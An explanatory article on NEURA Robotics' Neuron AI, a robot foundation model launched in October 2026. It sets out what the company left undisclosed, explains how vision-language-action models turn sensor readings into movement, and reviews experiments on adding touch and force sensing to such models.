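# NEURA Robotics' Neuron AI: a robot foundation model with touch, hearing and memory

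## What did NEURA launch, and what has it not disclosed?

Neuron AI is a robot foundation model that NEURA Robotics, a German company from the Metzingen area south of Stuttgart, launched on 14 October 2026. A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on many tasks, and often on many robots, that engineers can adapt to new tasks. Engineers fix the movements of conventional industrial robots in advance, and the Dutch trade publication LINK Magazine points out that someone often has to adjust those movements when the product or process varies. A foundation model instead learns from many recorded examples and produces movements from current sensor readings. Developers hope that such a model will cope with objects and situations that nobody programmed it to handle.

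In the launch announcement, NEURA Robotics (2026) said that the model draws on 3D vision, touch and force, sound, robot state, language and memory. Robot state means the robot's own readings of its joint positions, speeds and forces. NEURA presents memory, which no sensor supplies, as the ability to keep track of what the robot has already done and of objects that have gone out of view. NEURA says the model encodes all of this, aligns it over time in one shared space and turns it into a single stream of action. The company does not explain the process further in the announcement.

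NEURA calls the design a Perception-Language-Action model, or PLA. The name is a variation on the vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot foundation model that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. In an interview for McKinsey's *The robotics tipping point*, David Reger, NEURA's founder and chief executive, called VLAs "completely the wrong way to go", arguing that vision alone cannot solve most tasks. One of NEURA's examples, which appears in Infobae's *Alemania estrena su primer ‘gimnasio’ para robots humanoides* (2026), is checking whether a fastener has engaged properly. But a PLA also takes in images and instructions and outputs movements, so from NEURA's description, Neuron AI seems to be a VLA with extra senses and a memory.

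The company also states that one model runs on five embodiments, meaning five robot bodies, each with its own joints, sensors and hands or grippers. NEURA did not name the five in the announcement, and they can't be identified from its catalogue. For the Automate trade show in Chicago in June, NEURA Robotics (2026) listed six robots and product lines: two humanoids, two lines of robot arm, a transport vehicle and a four-legged robot. It matters which five NEURA means, because running two similar arms from one network is a much smaller achievement than running an arm, a wheeled vehicle and a walking humanoid.

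NEURA says customers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. They do this on the Neuraverse, NEURA's software platform, which also distributes the finished skills to fleets of robots. Customers can keep their skills private or share them, according to NEURA. The company wants people to judge its progress by "Time-to-Skill", which is how long a robot takes to learn a new task and perform it reliably, but it gave no figure for this.

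NEURA says it developed and trained Neuron AI in-house in Metzingen, but it did not say in its announcement whether it trained the model from scratch or started from an existing one, such as GR00T N1 from the chipmaker Nvidia. NEURA's robots were already using GR00T N1, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automatica 2025*. NEURA also did not say where the computers used for training were located. In April 2026 it agreed to use Amazon's cloud to help train and deploy its robots, according to Amazon's *NEURA Robotics and AWS enter strategic collaboration to accelerate Physical AI* (2026), but neither company named Neuron AI as part of that agreement at the time.

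The launch material also doesn't make clear whether the model can run on the robot itself, without a cloud connection. NEURA has advertised on-board computing for years. In 2022, Reger claimed that NEURA's robots were the only ones with their AI inside the robot, according to Impact Lab's *NEURA Robotics Builds on Cognitive Cobots With 4NE-1 Humanoid* (2022). The October announcement contains no equivalent statement about Neuron AI. Google DeepMind, by contrast, introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device as a VLA optimised to run locally on robots (Parada, 2025). This matters in a factory or substation with patchy reception, because a robot that needs a distant server for each movement has to stop when the link fails. The Neuraverse does not settle the question, because a robot could download a skill from the cloud and then work offline.

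### Neuron AI, NEURON OS and the Neuraverse

Neuron AI is easy to confuse with NEURON OS, an earlier NEURA product. Neuron AI is a trained network that produces movements, while NEURON OS is an operating system, which runs other programs and gives them access to the hardware. The Robot Report described NEURON OS as the core of the Neuraverse, with support for sensor fusion (combining the readings of several sensors) and open interfaces that outside developers could use to build robot applications, as in an app store.

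NEURA did not explain at the launch how NEURON OS and Neuron AI fit together. Most likely NEURON OS carries sensor data to the model and the model's commands back towards the motors, as system software on robots usually does. The company adds to the confusion in its marketing. On its web page *The Neuraverse Ecosystem*, it describes the Neuraverse itself as an operating system and a "Universal Robotics Brain", whereas Reger presented Neuron AI as the brain at the October launch.

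### The company and its robots

Reger founded the business in 2019. It began as Han's Robot Germany and became NEURA in 2020, Impact Lab reported. Reger, 38, skipped university, taught himself engineering and built his first robots while working in Switzerland, according to The Indian Express' *In the AI ‘robogym,’ machines train to be more like humans*. Ermisch (2026) noted in *AI that gets hands-on* that the company's headquarters are in a former furniture store in Riederich, just outside Metzingen.

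NEURA's early products were collaborative robots, or cobots, which work near people. In 2021 it released MAiRA, a robot that recognises and picks objects, and billed it as the world's first "cognitive" robot. By the summer of 2022 the company was also exhibiting the lightweight arm LARA, the mobile assistant MiPA and the transport vehicle MAV. In 2026 the business outlet Inc. Russia reported that most of NEURA's revenue still comes from arms, mobile carts and combinations of the two, but NEURA does not publish its revenue. The latest accounts available in the German company register cover 2022 and show a loss of almost $7 million.

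The humanoid has taken longer. NEURA presented the first 4NE1 (pronounced "for anyone") in 2022. It was 170 cm tall, weighed about 60 kg and could carry 20 kg. Reger conceded that it needed more development and testing, and expected an initial release in 2023. Inc. Russia reported a price of about $110,000 for a later version, the Gen 3.5, while NEURA's website listed $62,000 for buyers of 20 or more. NEURA took reservations for the smaller 4NE1 Mini, with first deliveries in spring 2026, according to its trade listing, *NEURA Robotics GmbH Product*.

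NEURA promises to deliver five million humanoids by 2030, yet it will not reveal how many it has built, and one fell over backwards on stage at the Computex trade fair in June 2026. The robot, a 4NE1, had just walked on carrying a tray of hardware from the chip company Qualcomm, which blamed a communications fault that had set off a safe-falling mode.

Inc. Russia reported that a NEURA representative put the company's order book at more than $1.1 billion, half of it for cobots. NEURA also has a pipeline of possible deals, with varying degrees of commitment, that it values at $11 billion. About 80% of this pipeline relates to humanoids, training halls and the Neuraverse. Investors who put up as much as $1.4 billion in June were therefore paying largely for things that NEURA has yet to deliver in quantity. Neuron AI could reach customers sooner than the humanoid if it already runs on the arms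 NEURA sells today. NEURA did not say in the announcement which products ship with the model, or from what date.

### What NEURA has left out

The table compares NEURA's statements about Neuron AI with what other organisations have reported. The third column lists what is missing from the launch announcement.

| What NEURA states | What outside reports add | What NEURA left out |
|---|---|---|
| The model combines 3D vision, touch and force, sound, robot state, language and memory. | Infobae names Neuron AI as the control system of the newest 4NE1. | Number of parameters; control rate; whether the model runs without a cloud connection |
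| One model runs on five embodiments with different grippers and hands. | Companies training robots in Munich can choose among humanoids, mobile assistants and arms, according to Infobae. | Names of the five robots; success rates on any of them |
| Training data come from real robots, simulation and people in sensor suits. | NEURA, Bosch and other companies are equipping more than 1,000 workers with such suits, The Indian Express reported. | Hours of data, in total or by source |
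| NEURA developed and trained the model in-house in Metzingen. | NEURA's robots used Nvidia's GR00T N1 in 2025, according to Robotics 24/7. | Base model, if there was one; training hardware |
| Customers can fine-tune the model and distribute skills through the Neuraverse. | Customers will pay $300,000 to $550,000 for a demonstration project with annual training and service fees, Inc. Russia reported. | Price of the model; access to its weights |
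| Time-to-Skill is a central measure of progress. | Infobae gives no measured learning time. | Any measured Time-to-Skill; benchmark results; a technical paper |

Without Neuron AI's parameter count, its control rate or the name of its processor, nobody outside the company can work out how fast it reacts. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count gives a rough idea of how much computing the model needs each time it chooses a movement. The control rate is the number of commands the robot receives per second. It tends to fall as the parameter count rises, because a larger network on the same processor generally takes longer to respond. Reaction speed is especially important for tasks that rely on touch. When The Indian Express visited the Munich training hall, one robot was practising how to tighten its grip on a glass as it filled with water, a correction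 it has to make before the glass slips.

NEURA names three sources of training data but does not give the total hours or the share from each source. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how much physical experience the model was trained on or how much of it came from real robots. NEURA's description would fit a model trained mostly in simulation or one trained mostly on factory work.

NEURA describes access to Neuron AI through its own platform and mentions no download of the model's weights, the parameter values set by training. Anyone with the weights could run the model on their own robot and test it without asking permission. Without them, outside researchers would presumably need to be customers or partners. In the announcement, NEURA refers readers to a product page for more information and cites no technical paper.

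The most basic figure missing from NEURA's announcement is the success rate, the share of attempts at a task that a robot completes under stated conditions. NEURA gave none for any task on any robot. Neither Infobae's report at the end of October nor the German news agency's report on a new partnership in early November contains a success rate, a parameter count or hours of training data. A company can have ordinary commercial reasons for withholding such figures, and their absence doesn't indicate that the model performs badly. But almost everything the public knows so far about the inside of Neuron AI comes from NEURA.

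### From the launch to the power grid

The model's first public event came within a week. NEURA announced that a 4NE1 would carry out an eleven-minute laundry sequence without human help at Nvidia's GTC Berlin conference, from 20 to 22 October 2026.

On 22 October, the last day of the conference, NEURA and the Technical University of Munich opened the TUM RoboGym beside Munich Airport. It is one of the company's NEURA Gyms, halls where its robots perform tasks to produce training data and test skills. Companies from more than ten sectors had been training their processes there since September, according to NEURA figures reported by Infobae.

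NEURA unveiled its 4NE1 Gen 4 robot on the same day. It has a narrower body, a black textile skin and more precise hands, and NEURA says it weighs 20% less than its predecessor. The robot was also shown at GTC Berlin, and Infobae reported that it already operates at NEURA's own sites. NEURA has built reflexes into each arm and leg, under the name Smart Limbs, so that a limb can react on its own. If that description is right, some of the robot's quickest reactions probably do not pass through Neuron AI. NEURA would then need to specify whether any control rate it publishes refers to the model or to the limbs.

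NEURA has also partnered with the Austrian company NXAI to develop memory technology for robots. When LINK Magazine covered the project, the partners had not announced any concrete industrial applications or results.

The most detailed plan for using Neuron AI outside a training hall dates from 5 November 2026. NEURA, the energy company E.ON and the eastern German utility enviaM want humanoid robots to help inspect the electricity grid and monitor important installations such as substations, as reported in dpa-AFX's *Humanoide Roboter sollen Stromnetz-Fachkräfte entlasten*. The partners will also examine whether robots could take over strenuous, repetitive or potentially dangerous work. They favour a humanoid because these sites were built for people. They argue that a machine with legs and hands could use the stairs and doors and work around the control cabinets without the building having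 to be converted.

None of this has happened yet. The robots will first go to the TUM RoboGym, where grid specialists will demonstrate procedures while sensors record the robots' movements. Simulation will add situations the demonstrations do not cover. Under the plan, NEURA's Neuron AI will interpret sounds, touch and forces as well as images. The partners will then check the trained skills on real robots, and enviaM's network subsidiary, Mitnetz Strom, intends to try them in live grid operation. The companies say E.ON and enviaM will keep control of their data and the skills they train. The companies expect only "initial practical experience" in 2027, according to the English version of the agency report, NewsBreak's *Humanoid robots to be trained to support German grid workers*. Neither version of the report gives the number of robots, the budget or how reliable the robots must be before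 they enter a working substation.

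## How does a robot foundation model turn sensor readings into movement?

NEURA describes the inside of Neuron AI in one sentence. Other developers have published much more about their models, and the designs are similar enough that one can serve as a guide to the rest. A good example is π0.7, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's inputs, its timing and the size of its main parts.

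### From camera to motor

Suppose someone has asked a two-armed robot to peel vegetables, and the next step is to pick up the peeler. The cycle begins when the computer reads the sensors. π0.7 receives pictures from up to four cameras: one facing forwards, one on each wrist and sometimes one facing backwards. It also receives a few older pictures from each camera, the angles of the robot's joints, and the instruction as text.

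Pictures, angles and words come in different formats, so the model uses encoders to convert each kind of input into tokens. A token is a list of numbers representing a small piece of input, such as a patch of a picture or part of a word. The encoder for joint angles can be very simple. π0.7 multiplies the short list of angles by a table of learned numbers to produce a list as long as the other tokens. In π0, an earlier model from the same company, each picture or word token is 2,048 numbers long (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*).

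A robot with more joints produces a longer list of angles. *GR00T H N1.7*, a variant of Nvidia's robot model GR00T, handles this by padding the shorter lists to a fixed length and using a separate encoder for each type of robot's joint readings. The large network that receives the encoders' output can then be the same for every robot.

That network is a transformer, the type also used in chatbots. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which calculates how relevant the other tokens are to each token and blends in information from them accordingly. The transformer repeats this through many layers, so the token for the word "peeler" can become linked to the patches of the picture that show the peeler.

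Most of π0.7's transformer comes from Gemma 3, a vision-language model that Google trained on pictures and text. Robot developers call this part the backbone. It can recognise a peeler before they train it on how to move.

The action head turns the backbone's results into movement. In π0.7 it is a smaller transformer called the action expert, with 860 million parameters to the backbone's 4 billion. It outputs 50 future actions at once, a group called an action chunk. Each action usually contains a target angle for every joint and a setting for each gripper.

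Motor controllers then carry out the chunk. If the model gives a hand position instead of joint angles, the software first works out which angles would put the hand there. π0.7's robots use a PD (proportional-derivative) controller, a short formula that long predates neural networks in robotics. The controller pushes a joint harder the further it is from its target. It also damps the motion so the arm does not overshoot. The computer then reads the sensors again and starts the next cycle.

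### Two ways to produce an action

A language model generates text one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Developers can make such a model control a robot by adding tokens for movements to the vocabulary, so that it generates movements much as it generates text. For example, if a joint turns through 180 degrees, 256 tokens can cover that range in steps of about 0.7 degrees.

Generating a robot's movements one token at a time is slow because the movements require many numbers. A version of GR00T that flattens T-shirts, documented on Hugging Face as *GR00T N1.7*, outputs 40 actions per chunk. Each action has 14 numbers, for six joints and a gripper on each of two arms. A model that generated one token per number would need 560 sequential passes through the network to finish a chunk. A method called FAST shortens the wait by compressing the sequence into fewer tokens, as *Δ Flow Matching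 for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

With flow matching, the model starts with a chunk of random numbers and adjusts them all together, in a few steps, until they describe a movement, instead of writing the numbers one by one. Many image generators turn noise into a picture in a similar way.

To train the network, developers mix a real movement with noise:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here A is an action chunk from a demonstration, usually by a person. ε (epsilon) is a chunk of random numbers of the same size, and τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions in which the two are mixed. The mixture, A_τ, is pure noise at τ = 0 and the demonstrated movement at τ = 1. The network receives A_τ, τ and the tokens from the sensors and the instruction, and must predict A − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the demonstration. Training adjusts the network's parameters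 to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and A − ε.

For example, if a chunk contains only one number, with a demonstrated value of A = 0.2 and noise of ε = 1.0, the target is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Halfway along, at τ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.6 and the target is still −0.8, because the path is a straight line. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to aim for, so the model starts from the noise and follows its own predictions. If it predicts −0.8 at each of ten steps, each step changes the value by 0.1 × −0.8 = −0.08. The value goes from 1.0 to 0.92, then to 0.84, and reaches 0.2 after the tenth step.

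*π0* prints the target the other way round, as ε − A, which appears to be a slip. Black and colleagues generate actions by adding the prediction at each step, and with ε − A the value in the example would rise from 1.0 to 1.8. *SeqVLA* (2025), which builds on π0, also describes a straight path between the noise and the demonstrated action.

Flow matching is useful when there is more than one right answer, unlike in the example, where the only right answer was 0.2. Suppose half the recorded demonstrations steer the gripper to the left of a cup and half steer it to the right. A network trained to give the single answer with the smallest squared error would output the average path, which runs straight into the cup. With flow matching, the random starting numbers tip the model towards one side or the other. The predicted direction changes along the way as one side becomes more likely, so the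 model needs several small steps instead of one big jump.

Developers can also use both methods in one model. In π0.7, the backbone learns to predict FAST tokens while the action expert learns flow matching. Ai and colleagues stop the action expert's training from altering the backbone because they consider training on tokens more stable. During operation, the robot uses only flow matching to produce movements.

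### Why the model can be slower than the motors

A chunk of 50 actions, carried out at 50 actions per second, covers one second of movement. The motors need a new target every 20 milliseconds, but the model has much longer than that to produce the next chunk.

Black and colleagues timed π0 on a consumer graphics card. The image encoders took 14 milliseconds, the backbone's pass over the pictures and text took 32, and the ten steps of flow matching took 27, for a total of 73 milliseconds. The ten steps were quick because π0 stores and reuses the backbone's results, so only the small action expert has to run at each step. Sending the data over Wi-Fi to a computer off the robot added another 13 milliseconds. At one action per pass, π0 would have been more than three times too slow for the motors.

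Robots rarely carry out a whole chunk, however. Most of the robots running π0 replaced each chunk after 25 actions, or half a second, and π0.7 does so after 15 or 25. The robot doesn't use new pictures to correct a chunk while carrying it out, so a longer chunk can delay its response to something unexpected. For example, a glass might slip from the gripper just after the cameras have taken their pictures. If π0.7 replaces its chunk after 15 actions, it gets the next pictures 0.3 seconds later and needs up to 0.127 seconds to work out a response. By then the glass could have fallen about 90 centimetres.

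The arm also keeps moving while the model calculates the next chunk of actions. At 50 actions per second, it completes about six more actions from the old chunk during the 0.127-second calculation, and the new chunk has to continue the movement smoothly. Ai and colleagues therefore simulated delays of up to 12 actions during training, so that the model would learn to continue from movements already under way.

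Anything faster has to happen outside the model. At the GTC Berlin conference in October 2026, Nvidia presented a humanoid from the German company Agile Robots whose hands have force control running 1,000 times a second. A controller like that could make 300 corrections in the 0.3 seconds between two of π0.7's readings. It can tighten a grip by itself, but it can't work out that the glass is too full and should go back on the table. Based on the company's description, NEURA's Smart Limbs appear to do this kind of fast local control.

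### From RT-2 to the models of 2026

The best-known early VLA is RT-2, which Zitkovich and colleagues published in 2023. The hope behind the approach is that such models "transfer web knowledge to robotic control", in the words of the paper's title (as cited in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, 2026). Black and colleagues describe the VLAs of that generation as vision-language models that produced actions much as they produced text.

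A year later, π0 kept the vision-language backbone and replaced the text-like actions with flow matching. It had 3.3 billion parameters, including 300 million in the new action expert. Black and colleagues said this design let them control robots at up to 50 actions per second for jobs such as folding laundry, which had been very hard for earlier VLAs.

Physical Intelligence has kept to that plan. π0.7, from April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters and needs five flow-matching steps where π0 used ten. Its instructions can include pictures of the desired result. The model runs on an H100, an expensive data-centre processor. In October the company opened a cloud service for its latest models, and Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows customers using the service for jobs from cooking to driving a wheel loader. Most of those robots got their movements from the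 company's servers, and some users had network problems.

Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 is smaller, at 3 billion parameters. Like π0.7, it consists mainly of a vision-language backbone and an action head that uses flow matching. Nvidia was still building on it in October. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* explains how to run the model on a computer that fits inside a robot.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind VLA that moves an entire humanoid, including its legs. Its predecessors controlled only the upper body. According to *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a smaller version for robots without a reliable connection takes text, images and robot state and outputs actions as numbers. Google does not say there whether this version uses tokens or flow matching.

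Researchers are still trying to make flow matching faster, since each step adds delay. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* proposes starting from the actions the robot has just carried out instead of random numbers. This seems sensible because an arm's next movement usually resembles its last one.

### Slow planning and fast action

A one-second chunk is too short to cover a job like cleaning a kitchen, so the robot also has to break the job into steps, such as opening the fridge door, and check when each step is finished. These decisions come up at most once every few seconds and need more reasoning than the movements do, so developers often give them to a separate, slower model.

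Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks to people, works out the steps and hands them to the VLA, then follows progress until the task is done. It takes text, images, video and sound as input and outputs only text (Google DeepMind, 2026).

π0.7 can work with two slower helpers. One has the same architecture as π0.7 and writes the next step in words. The other is an image generator that draws how the scene should look once the step has succeeded. Each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, far too long for the control cycle. The generator therefore works in the background and supplies new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes. π0.7 uses whichever words and pictures are the latest.

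Nvidia divides the work within GR00T itself. The backbone, which Nvidia calls System 2, breaks down the task. The action head, System 1, combines the backbone's output with live readings from the joints and produces the motor commands.

A separate planner creates a bottleneck, because the action model receives only what the planner passes on. If a microphone feeds only the planner, the planner can signal the action model to start the next step when a connector clicks into place. But the action model never receives the sound itself, so the robot can't use the sound to adjust its push while the connector is going in.

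### What NEURA's sentence fits

In its launch announcement, NEURA Robotics said Neuron AI encodes its inputs, aligns them "in one shared space over time" and produces a "single stream of action". Most of this matches the cycle described above.

The "shared space" is probably the usual arrangement, in which all tokens have the same length and go through the same transformer. Black and colleagues use almost the same phrase for π0, whose encoders put images into the same space as words. NEURA could also mean that it trained the encoders to produce similar tokens for the sound and the feel of the same click, which is a more demanding requirement.

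Matching readings from different senses over time is a problem that models with only cameras hardly have. A camera taking 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds between pictures, and a click can begin and end in that gap. A microphone recording 16,000 values a second collects more than 500 in the same time. The model has to match the click to the right picture and the right fingertip reading. If the model runs only every 0.3 seconds, like π0.7 at its quickest, its sound encoder has to cover all the sound since the last run, or the model can miss the click. NEURA doesn't say how much time one sound or touch token covers.

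Either tokens or flow matching could produce the "single stream of action". The phrase suggests that one output covers the arms, hands and any other moving parts, but NEURA does not say so.

At least two designs fit NEURA's whole sentence. NEURA may feed data from all the senses into the backbone, as π0.7 does with pictures and joint angles. Or it may send touch and force directly to the action head and use the backbone only for pictures and words. Black and colleagues did this with joint angles in π0, partly to avoid disturbing what the backbone had learned before training on robot data. The second design would suit quick reactions better, because developers could run the small action head more often than the backbone. A design like Google's, in which only the planner receives sound, fits the sentence badly because sound would not share a space with touch and robot state.

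NEURA's description leaves most of the other details open, as a comparison with three current models makes plain.

| | π0.7 | GR00T N1.7 | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Neuron AI, according to NEURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Current and recent images, joint angles, text, pictures of the goal | Images, robot state, text | Images, robot state, text | 3D vision, touch, force, sound, robot state, language, memory |
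| How it produces actions | Flow matching, 5 steps | Flow matching, 4 steps in the T-shirt version | Not stated | Not stated |
| Actions per chunk | 50 | 40 in the T-shirt version | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who or what plans the steps | A separate planner or a person | The model's own backbone | Google recommends adding a reasoning model | Not stated |
| Where it runs | Data-centre processor | Can run on a computer inside the robot | On the robot | Not stated |

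NEURA's plans with Qualcomm hint at the missing entries. In March 2026 NEURA Robotics (2026) announced a partnership that stressed reasoning on the robot itself. The two companies planned "Brain + Nervous System" designs, which Computer Weekly's *Neura Robotics* describes as combining perception, reasoning and planning with very fast control. This sounds like the usual split between slow and fast parts, but the plan came seven months before Neuron AI launched, and NEURA may have built the model differently. NEURA also lists planning among the abilities in its laundry demonstration, without saying which part of the system does it.

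Neuron AI's backbone is equally uncertain. In its GTC Berlin announcement, Nvidia named Sereact and Bear Robotics as companies that train GR00T further for their own products, but mentioned NEURA only as a user of its simulation software for Neuron AI. This is weak evidence that Neuron AI does not build on GR00T, and it doesn't rule out some other existing model. Jens Buchner, who leads NEURA's foundation-model team, talked about the company's daily training routine in *The daily loop*, an article by Weights & Biases, which supplies software to NEURA. He named neither a backbone nor a method for producing actions.

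### Is a PLA a new kind of model?

Reger objects that VLAs are trained on video, and he told McKinsey that nobody learns to swim by watching one. This is a fair objection to learning from video alone, but it applies less well to existing VLAs. Physical Intelligence trains π0.7 on recordings from real robots, including failed attempts, as well as on videos of people. The model also receives joint angles, as π0 did in 2024, so neither model has to rely on cameras alone.

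Joint angles even give a little information about touch. When an arm presses against a table, its joints stop short of their target angles, and a model that receives both the measured and target angles could in principle learn to recognise the difference. This is a poor substitute for a fingertip sensor, which can detect a light contact or the start of a slip. Reger is right that the VLAs described here lack a direct sense of touch.

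But developers have already added features to VLAs without renaming them. π0.7 has a memory of recent camera pictures, a planner and pictures of the goal, and Ai and colleagues still call it a VLA. NEURA says it changed Neuron AI's architecture to introduce memory, as Physical Intelligence also did. By the same standard, a model with memory, touch and hearing is still a VLA.

The extra senses are hard to add. A developer can download a backbone already trained on huge numbers of pictures and sentences, but no touch dataset of that scale exists. NEURA has to record much of the touch data itself and then keep the new inputs from degrading what the backbone already does well. Its description of the model doesn't show whether it has solved these problems in an original way, so "Perception-Language-Action" is best read as a label for the model's inputs.

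A real difference in design would probably be in the timing. For example, NEURA could let touch correct a movement while the robot is still carrying out a chunk. If touch readings enter the model only as often as camera images, Neuron AI will respond to a slipping glass no sooner than a VLA of the same speed, unless a controller in the hand reacts first.

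## What can touch and sound tell a robot that cameras cannot?

In its launch announcement, NEURA Robotics gave three examples of what cameras miss. A robot needs sound and touch to know that a lock has opened. With touch, a robot can grasp an object it can't see. And a welding robot can judge a seam by the sound of the welding. NEURA published no test results for any of these, but the signal the robot would need can be worked out from the physics of each task.

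A lock often looks the same from the outside whether it is open or shut, because the moving parts are inside, but a hand on the key can feel the difference. The torque, or twisting force, needed to turn the key rises as it works against a spring or bolt, then drops suddenly when the mechanism gives way. The moving part then hits a stop, sending a brief vibration through the metal and the air, which people hear as a click. These signals are not quite proof that the lock has turned, because a key that snaps also produces a drop in torque and a sharp noise, so a careful robot would still pull on the door.

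When an object is inside a bag or behind a box, touch sensors can measure where it presses on the robot's fingers and how hard, which cameras cannot show. Pressure near the edge of a fingertip indicates a poor grip, and the pattern of pressure gives a rough idea of the object's shape. NEURA's claim is plausible here because other researchers have done something comparable. The survey *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Xiang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) describes robot hands that rotate objects without seeing them, some of which sense only whether there is contact.

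In arc welding, much of the noise comes from the electric arc and from molten metal crossing it. A steady arc makes an even sound and a disturbance changes it, so a microphone can detect problems while the robot is still welding. But the microphone may miss a crack that forms later, as the metal cools. To support this example, NEURA would have to compare the robot's assessments of its welds with what inspectors found by X-raying the seams or cutting them open.

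### What touch sensors measure

Every touch sensor measures contact indirectly, through a soft or springy part that deforms when an object presses on it. The sensor turns this deformation into an electrical signal. Sensors differ mainly in how many points they measure and in which directions.

A force-torque sensor has one measuring unit, usually in the wrist or a fingertip. The six-axis type measures the push along three directions and the twist around each, so it outputs six numbers. It is precise, but it can't show which part of a finger is touching the object. It does respond to contact further away. If a peg held in the gripper catches on the rim of a hole, the force travels through the peg to the wrist. Xiang and colleagues note that even a very imprecise reading of the force's direction is enough to guide the peg in.

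A tactile skin spreads many small sensors over a surface. A typical array has 4 to 100 sensors, several millimetres apart, and each measures how hard something presses straight into it. The readings show where the contact is and the object's rough outline, but not its texture. Engineers can also cover a humanoid's whole body with this skin so that the robot can detect when it bumps into something.

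The most detailed touch readings come from fingertips with a small camera inside, which films the back of a soft pad. When an object presses into the pad, the camera records the shape of the dent. In some versions, the camera also tracks dots printed on the pad to show how the surface stretches sideways. These fingertips are bulky, which is a drawback in a humanoid hand.

Sideways force, or shear, is what pulls an object out of a grip. A gripper with two fingers holding a glass must press on each side with a force of at least

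F = mg / (2μ)

Here m is the mass of the glass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ (mu) is the coefficient of friction, which depends on both surfaces. For a 300-gram glass and a μ of 0.5, F is 2.9 newtons. Pouring in 300 grams of water doubles it to 5.9 newtons. If the outside of the glass then gets wet and μ falls to 0.3, F rises to 9.8 newtons. A camera could follow the water level, but it can't measure μ.

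Robots rarely know μ either, so they look for signs of slipping, such as a faint vibration, a tiny movement of the object or a stretching of the fingertip's surface. Part of the contact surface usually slips before the whole object moves. Engineers call this incipient slip, and detecting it gives a robot time to tighten its grip.

NEURA says Neuron AI takes in tactile and force data, but its announcement doesn't name the sensors. A wrist sensor alone would detect the glass getting heavier, but probably not the start of a slip.

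### Experiments with and without touch

*ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether force readings improve π0. A robot arm had to press the pump on a bottle, insert a plug, insert a USB drive, wipe a whiteboard and peel a cucumber. The researchers collected about 50 demonstrations per task and tested each model 10 to 20 times on each task. They used an estimate of the force and torque on the gripper, with no sensor in the fingers.

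Without force readings, π0 succeeded in 37.3% of attempts. When the researchers appended the readings to the robot state, it succeeded in 40.2%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts. Their model, ForceVLA, succeeded in 60.5%. It combines force readings with the backbone's output in a set of small networks, and a learned switch selects which of them process each token.

The score depended heavily on where force entered the model. In a separate comparison, π0 scored 45% without force. Feeding force through the same kind of small networks before the backbone reduced the score to zero, while doing so after the backbone raised it to 80%. Yu and colleagues conclude that force disrupts the backbone if it enters too early. Their results only partly support this, because a simpler way of adding force before the backbone scored 55%, better than using no force.

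Force readings were particularly useful when the cameras had a poor view. With the plug and socket partly hidden, π0 succeeded in 60% of attempts and ForceVLA in 90%. Simply appending the force readings lowered π0's success rate to 30%.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *SimpleTouch*, with 100 simulated attempts per model on each of six tasks. They started from π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, which had an average success rate of 46.3% with cameras alone. A version with touch, FTP-π0.5, averaged 45.2%. The averages were close because touch helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It raised success at inserting a tube, where the robot had to feel for a tight fit, from 34% to 72%. But it cut success at lifting a can, where cameras had mostly been enough, from 59% to 26%.

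The researchers' own design, SimpleTouch, avoided this trade-off and averaged 77.5%. It uses an encoder already trained on touch readings and leaves it unchanged. A separate network, the tactile expert, prepares the encoder's tokens for the action head. During training, the tactile expert also predicts the next touch readings, so it learns how contact develops as well as which movements to make. The robot skips these predictions in operation to avoid slowing down. On a real robot, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks, SimpleTouch averaged 71.3% and π0.5 averaged 37.5%, but SimpleTouch inserted a USB plug in only 30% of attempts.

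It is not yet clear how much of such a gain comes from predicting touch. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports an average of 70% on five tasks for a model that both receives and predicts touch. The average fell to 42% without the prediction and to 26% without any touch. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), prediction added only 1.25 percentage points, or one attempt out of 80, while letting the touch and vision tokens exchange information in both directions added almost 14 points.

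The gain also depends on which camera-only model the researchers choose for comparison. *TacPAC* (2026) reports 64% across five real tasks with touch and 22% for the same design without it, a gap of 42 points. But π0.5, which uses only cameras, scored 36% on those tasks, which reduces the gap to 28 points. The smaller gap is a better guide for a buyer, who would be choosing between good models with and without touch.

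| Experiment | Tasks and attempts per model | Cameras only | Touch added in a simpler way | Full design with touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 5 tasks, 10 to 20 attempts each | 37.3% | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, simulation | 6 tasks, 100 attempts each | 46.3% | 45.2% | 77.5% |
| *ForeTac-VLA* | 4 tasks, 20 attempts each | 58.75% | 68.75% | 95% |
| *TacPAC* | 5 tasks, 20 attempts each | 22% (π0.5: 36%) | 33% | 64% |
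| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* | 5 tasks | 26% | 42% | 70% |

These results support Reger's view that touch matters, at least for the tasks in the table. But the researchers chose tasks in which contact is important, and each team tested its own design. In its developers' experiments, *Tactile-VLA* (2025) plugged in a USB connector in 35% of attempts, compared with 5% for π0, and a charger in 90%, compared with 40%. But when Yang and colleagues tested it in their simulation, it averaged 41.8%, below π0.5 with cameras alone. The tasks were different, so both results can be right, but a customer couldn't have predicted the second from the first.

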